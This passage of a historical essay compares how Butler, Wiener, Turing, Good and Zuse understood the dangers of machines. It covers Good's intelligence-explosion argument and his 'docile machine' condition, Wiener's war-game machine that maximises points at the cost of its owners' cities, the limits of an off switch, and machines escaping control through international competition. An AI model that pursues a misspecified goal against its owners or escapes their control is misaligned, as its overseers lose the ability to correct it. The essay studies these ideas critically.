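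The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. If every round takes the same time, *r* = 1.1 gives exponential growth. If faster machines make each round take nine-tenths as long as the one before, and the first takes a year, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years. But if each round takes twice as long as the last, and the first takes a day, fifty rounds take about three trillion years. Good's argument establishes that a feedback loop is possible, but how fast it would run is an empirical question, on which he had no data.

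In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", the evaluator METR (November 2026) measured tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It reported that the length of task AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. On a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models reached up to 27 hours. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", OpenAI (November 2026) looked at research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these unaided in October, up from 23% in March. So machines now do a substantial part of the work of designing machines, as Good assumed they would. These figures do not give a value for *r*, which depends on how much each generation adds to the next.

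Good's condition that the machine be docile has had less attention than the intelligence explosion. It is a strange condition because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, and if the machine is not docile, its advice is worthless. The condition makes more sense if the first machine is docile and people use its advice to keep control of later ones, but then control of the later machines depends on making the first one docile.

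Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He later changed his mind, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013). Barrat quotes an autobiographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when he received an award as a computer pioneer, but did not read out at the ceremony. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

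The note is known only through Barrat, and Good's word "suspects" is cautious. But the text is Good's own, and his reason, competition, is close to Butler's.

### How far Zuse went

Zuse had most of the parts of Good's argument eight years before Good published it. He believed that machines might become better inventors than people, and he had long thought that machines could design things. He had also conceived of a workshop that could build computers and copies of itself. If the computers it built were better inventors than Zuse, they could presumably design a better workshop, which would build better computers.

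He does not seem to have taken that last step. In Taylor and Dorin's account of the lecture, the development ends with superior invention, and Zuse does not ask what the superior inventors would do next. He came closest in his 1979 Hamburg speech, where he discussed von Neumann's theoretical model of self-reproduction. In that model, a grid of simple cells can be set up to act as a computer and build another computer beside it. Zuse said that some starting patterns could direct the construction of more and more powerful computers, step by step.

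Zuse described machines building better machines, but by a different process from Good's feedback. In Zuse's version, the starting pattern contains the laws of growth, as a fertilised egg does. An egg develops step by step into something far more complex, but this development stops when the animal is grown. Good's loop depends instead on each new machine being a better designer than the last. Zuse did not say that his computers would improve at an increasing rate or without limit.

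Nor did he talk about losing control of them, either in that speech or at Lund eight years later. He usually described computers as something for people to use. Horst Zuse, in *Der lange Weg zum Computer* (2016), quotes his father's autobiography on the purpose of the early work, which was to take systematic steps towards *Intelligenzverstärkung*, the amplification of intelligence. The intelligence to be amplified was presumably human. When Zuse proposed in 1964 that a carpet manufacturer should use a computer to design its patterns, he meant it as a new tool for the craftsman and not as a replacement. (Everyone involved opposed the idea, and he lost the contract.)

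Some people who thought at length about superior machines did not fear them. Taylor and Dorin describe a 1961 lecture in Moscow in which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked whether self-reproducing machines could evolve into machines more perfect than the originals. He saw no fundamental reason why not, and he thought people should be proud of being able to create such things. Zuse was similarly optimistic, but in these speeches he did not raise the question of fear, which Kolmogorov raised and answered.

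This is clearest in the political part of Zuse's Hamburg speech. He said the world was moving towards administering and controlling the whole globe with the help of gigantic data-processing systems. Turing or Wiener would probably have asked at this point who would be controlling whom. Zuse instead said that governing was the hardest of all jobs, that hardly anyone had yet recognised what artificial intelligence could contribute to it, and that failures in the field should not discourage his listeners.

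## Where each saw the danger, and what each proposed

Wiener discussed three dangers more fully than Zuse, Butler, Turing or Good did: powerful machines may escape the control of the people who run them, those people may keep control and use the machines badly, and people who live among machines may come to resemble them.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Wiener gave his clearest account of machines escaping control in his 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that a machine can surpass its makers, contrary to the common reassurance that it has only what they put into it. His example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. The program improved with practice and, by Wiener's account, could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours. Samuel knew every rule he had given it and could in principle have worked out why it made any particular move, but the game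 would have been over before he finished. Wiener wrote that human criticism of a fast machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

Losing at checkers is harmless, but Wiener expected armed forces to train machines on war games in the same way. Suppose such a machine scores one point for each enemy base destroyed, and nobody thinks to subtract points for cities lost at home (the figures are illustrative, not Wiener's). If one plan destroys 60 bases and loses no cities, while another destroys 70 and loses ten cities, the machine would choose the second without any malfunction. If each lost city took off two points, the second plan would score only 50 and the machine would choose the first. Wiener warned that a machine set to win on points would do so even if that meant losing everything its owners cared about, including national survival.

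He found the same problem in old stories, which he retold in *God & Golem, Inc.* In "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then brings them exactly that sum as compensation for the son's death. Wiener said that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to carry out instructions just as literally. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a different mistake. He does want the broom to fetch water, but he does not know the spell that stops it.

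Speed makes both mistakes worse. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a driver who sees the wall too late. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers nearly 28 metres in the second or so a driver may need to react. A computer running at a million steps a second takes about a million steps in that time. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He added in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* that being able to turn a machine off is not enough, because somebody has to know that the danger point has come, and building the machine does not guarantee that knowledge. This is a good answer to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments.

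Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He mentioned the Greek philosophers who belonged to less intelligent Romans and must often have ended up directing their masters. This argument is weaker than the one about purposes, because a human slave resists out of wishes of his own, and Wiener had given no reason to think that machines would have any. The comparison still holds in one respect, since a clever servant finds ways of doing a job that the master did not foresee and therefore did not forbid.

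Wiener wrote in *God & Golem* that designers must foresee every step of the process, instead of looking a little way ahead and dealing with new difficulties as they arise. This is hard to do, since by his own account the designer of a learning machine cannot foresee what it will learn. His more practical suggestion was to combine people and machines, for example by having an expert reader correct a translating machine's output and using the corrections to train it. This works for translation because nobody minds waiting for the reader, but it would not help with the war machine.

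### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered four months later, also in *Science*, with a short piece, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation — A Refutation". He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed. He saw an unbridgeable gap between carrying out human wishes and having a will, however far this went.

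Samuel was right to object to the talk of slaves, and like Wiener, he wanted people to keep the responsibility. But he mostly refuted a claim that Wiener's warning did not depend on. The war machine in Wiener's example has no will, and its makers put in everything that comes out, including the scoring rule that leaves out their own cities. Samuel's statement that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" also fairly describes the monkey's paw. To answer Wiener, he needed to show that people can predict what will follow from what they put in, and his own program was evidence that they cannot always do so.

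Samuel also made an exception for "neural nets", large numbers of simple units connected at random, which some researchers hoped to build and train by reward and punishment. He conceded that nobody would know the internal connections of such a machine, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. He thought the problem could wait, because the largest nets of the day were closer to a flatworm than to a human brain. If they ever became practical, he wrote, people would have to look at their implications much more closely than he or Wiener had done. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so by Samuel's own account his refutation does not cover them, although their designers lay out the connections and training adjusts only the strengths.

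### Wiener on rulers, generals and employers

During the war, Wiener tried to build a device that would predict where a distant aircraft would be when a shell reached it, 20 to 30 seconds after firing. After the war, an engineer at an aircraft company that was developing guided missiles asked him for a copy of one of his wartime reports. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* printed his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information is not necessarily an innocent act. He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and said he would publish nothing more that might do "damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". His refusal was a protest, since he admitted that the engineer could get the report elsewhere if he tried hard enough.

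Wiener was just as suspicious of governments. In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, which would govern by predicting how populations behave. Wiener took this up in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared that a person or a small group would use such a machine to increase their control over everybody else, or that rulers would govern as though people were as predictable as the machine's predictions required. He did not think it would seize power by itself. In *God & Golem* he added a motive, the wish to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by letting a machine make it. He thought the official who pushed the button in an atomic war would soothe his conscience this way.

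Wiener also worried about how employers would use automation. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and the next would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, so anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's terms. In 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, that the automatic factory was coming and would cause disastrous unemployment. He offered to support the union whether it tried to secure the profits for labour or to suppress the technology altogether. In the long run he wanted a society based on something other than buying and selling.

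Wiener expected the new machines to come into wide use within ten to twenty years and cause unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s. He was wrong about the date, since average annual unemployment in the United States stayed below 7 per cent throughout the 1950s and 1960s. Turing was less worried about work. He told his Manchester audience in 1951 that intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

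### Zuse and the wielders of power

Zuse never refused military work as Wiener did. His special-purpose calculators S1 and S2 helped the Henschel company make flying bombs, early guided missiles of the kind Wiener objected to. Goldstrasz and Pantle call the S1 a "military misuse of civilian equipment", because Zuse had developed his methods privately and for ordinary engineering. The historian Hellige is less forgiving in a later account based on Zuse's own papers, *Das Verhältnis Konrad Zuses zum Nationalsozialismus* (2015). He wrote it to advise the town of Velbert on whether to keep Zuse's name on a street.

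Hellige reports that Zuse never joined the Nazi party, and that his surviving papers contain no praise of Hitler or the regime. But from the start of the war he identified with the system increasingly as he rose within it. In diary notes and concept papers he considered how his machines and logical methods could make the Nazi state work better. He recommended them for military research, for the wartime labour shortage, and for reorganising the whole economy. Hellige stresses that Zuse did nothing to put these ideas into practice. Hellige describes the notes without quoting them, so it is hard to judge how detailed the plans were. He thinks Zuse took a long time to see how lucky he had been that his inventions never became part of the dictatorship's apparatus.

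Hellige attributes this more to a technocratic narrowing of vision than to opportunism. Zuse saw himself as an unpolitical engineer who only wanted to build his computer, and this made him a willing tool of the state, or nearly one. He complained that the regime was inefficient, disorganised and too slow to support his projects. Comparing him with Wiener needs some care, because Wiener wrote his letter in peacetime, as a professor whose university was not going to dismiss him, and had also worked on weapons during the war. Zuse avoided being sent to the front only by returning to Henschel. That explains why he took the job, but not why he wrote the notes, which Hellige says he did without direct pressure.

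Much later, Zuse wrote about the bargain himself. *Konrad Zuse*, a page of quotations, gives the passage from the 1993 translation of his autobiography (page X, in the preliminary pages). Zuse wrote that the inventor is too often an idealist who wants to improve the world and fails against harsh realities. To carry out his ideas, he has to "do business with the wielders of power", who have a sharper sense of reality. The German calls the inventor a "Faustian" idealist. The English mistakenly compares him to Mephisto, the devil with whom Faust makes a pact in Goethe's play. Zuse named military men and managers as the main powers of this kind today, but said he meant no value judgement. He thought an individual had little chance of avoiding such pacts.

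This is the nearest Zuse came to a warning about misuse. His reason was that inventions need money, and the people with money have purposes of their own. But the victim in this passage is the inventor, and Zuse did not discuss what the powerful might do to everybody else with a computer. The inventor's predicament clearly mattered to him. He lectured on it in Nuremberg in March 1983 under the title *Faust, Mephisto und Computer*, and published an English version, *Faust, Mephistopheles and computer* (1988), in a book on neural computers. He returned to it in *Faust, Mephistopheles und der Rechner* (1995), a talk in Namur, Belgium, less than four months before he died.

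### Governing the globe

Zuse's 1979 Hamburg remarks on administering and controlling the globe by computer show little caution, even though he had lived through the dictatorship and had had more than thirty years to think about it. The English version that Ceruzzi and colleagues printed makes him sound more doubtful than he was, because it reads "we must not be encouraged" by setbacks in the field, where the German has *entmutigen*, "discourage". It also leaves out his sentence on how hard governing is, which was his reason for wanting artificial intelligence to help with it.

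The German word for "controlling" here is *Beherrschung*, which can mean domination or mastery, as of a craft or a complicated process. Zuse probably meant something like mastery, because he was talking about how much work there was to do. Even so, he passed over the danger that Wiener had seen in Dubarle's governing machine almost thirty years before. Hellige's criticism of the wartime notes applies to this passage too, although by then Zuse was speaking in a democracy and had no regime to please.

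Zuse touched on unemployment in the same part of the speech. While scientists kept their computers to themselves, he said, nobody lost a job, and mathematicians were more in demand than ever. People took notice only when computers spread into the whole of economic and social life. West Germans had noticed by 1978, when *Der Spiegel* ran a cover on how the computer revolution was putting people out of work. Zuse said that these new uses required a language everybody involved could understand, but he did not say whether people were right to worry about their jobs. He complained that mathematicians had made computer science too abstract for practical people, though a common language might also help citizens check what the systems were doing.

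He ended the Hamburg speech by praising the West's "Faustian" way of thinking, which he contrasted with the static outlook of the Greeks. This is the vocabulary of Oswald Spengler, the conservative philosopher of history whom Zuse admired as a student, according to Hellige. Spengler, however, had warned in the second volume of *The Decline of the West* (1922) that Faustian man had become the slave of his creation. This warning about machines was available to Zuse in German, whether or not he ever read *Erewhon*, but he left it out of the speech.

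### People who become like computers

Zuse's best-known warning is that the danger of computers becoming like people is not as great as the danger of people becoming like computers. The quotations page *Konrad Zuse* gives it in German. The attribution to him is unconfirmed, since no speech or text of his that contains it has come to light. An almost identical saying is attributed to Sydney J. Harris, an American newspaper columnist, so the thought may have been a common one.

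Even if Zuse did say it, the sentence includes no reason. Wiener gave one in 1950. He wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings, it makes little difference that they are flesh and blood, because they have become parts of a machine. On this view, an army or an office can turn people into machine parts without computers, using paper forms. Wiener's argument also suggests looking for jobs in which nobody is free to use judgement. The saying attributed to Zuse is consistent with this, but it could as easily be a complaint about people who think too rigidly.

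### Butler's remedy

Only Butler proposed to get rid of the machines. At the end of his 1863 letter he called for war to the death against them, saying that well-wishers of the human race should destroy every machine, without exception, and go back to primitive life. If this was impossible, he added, that proved that "the mischief is already done" and that people were already slaves.

In *Erewhon*, Butler showed the harm that destroying the machines would do. The Erewhonians fight a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists, which is said to kill half the population. The victorious anti-machinists then destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on this figure after arguing for several years over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, which is just recent enough to be destroyed.

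The mangle is hard to read as anything but satire, and the call to arms in the letter is probably satire too. Butler had just explained that people could not live without machines, so his own argument ruled out his remedy. The remedy also ignores competition between nations. A country that smashes its machines is at the mercy of those that keep theirs, and at the end of the novel the narrator is looking for investors in a scheme to ship the Erewhonians to Queensland as labour for the sugar growers. But Butler could still be right about the danger, even though his remedy is absurd. If people depend on machines too heavily to give them up, and competition keeps them from slowing down, a remedy has to work with the machines still running. Wiener was the only one of the five who tried to describe such a remedy in any detail.

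| Author | Source of the danger | Who is at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Competition improves machines until people cannot live without them | Everybody, each for a sensible reason | Destroy the machines, probably as satire |
| Wiener | Machines pursue badly chosen purposes too fast to correct; rulers, generals and employers misuse them | People who set purposes carelessly, hide behind machines or use them to gain power | Choose purposes with great care, keep people checking the results, withhold dangerous work, protect labour |
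| Turing | Machines outthink people | Nobody in particular | Perhaps turn off the power at the right moments |
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine may not be docile; in 1998, international competition | Nobody in 1965; later, competing nations | Ask a docile machine how to control it; by 1998, none |
| Zuse | Inventors depend on the powerful; in an attributed saying, people become like computers | Chiefly military men and managers, though he disclaimed any value judgement | None; he thought individuals could hardly avoid the bargain |
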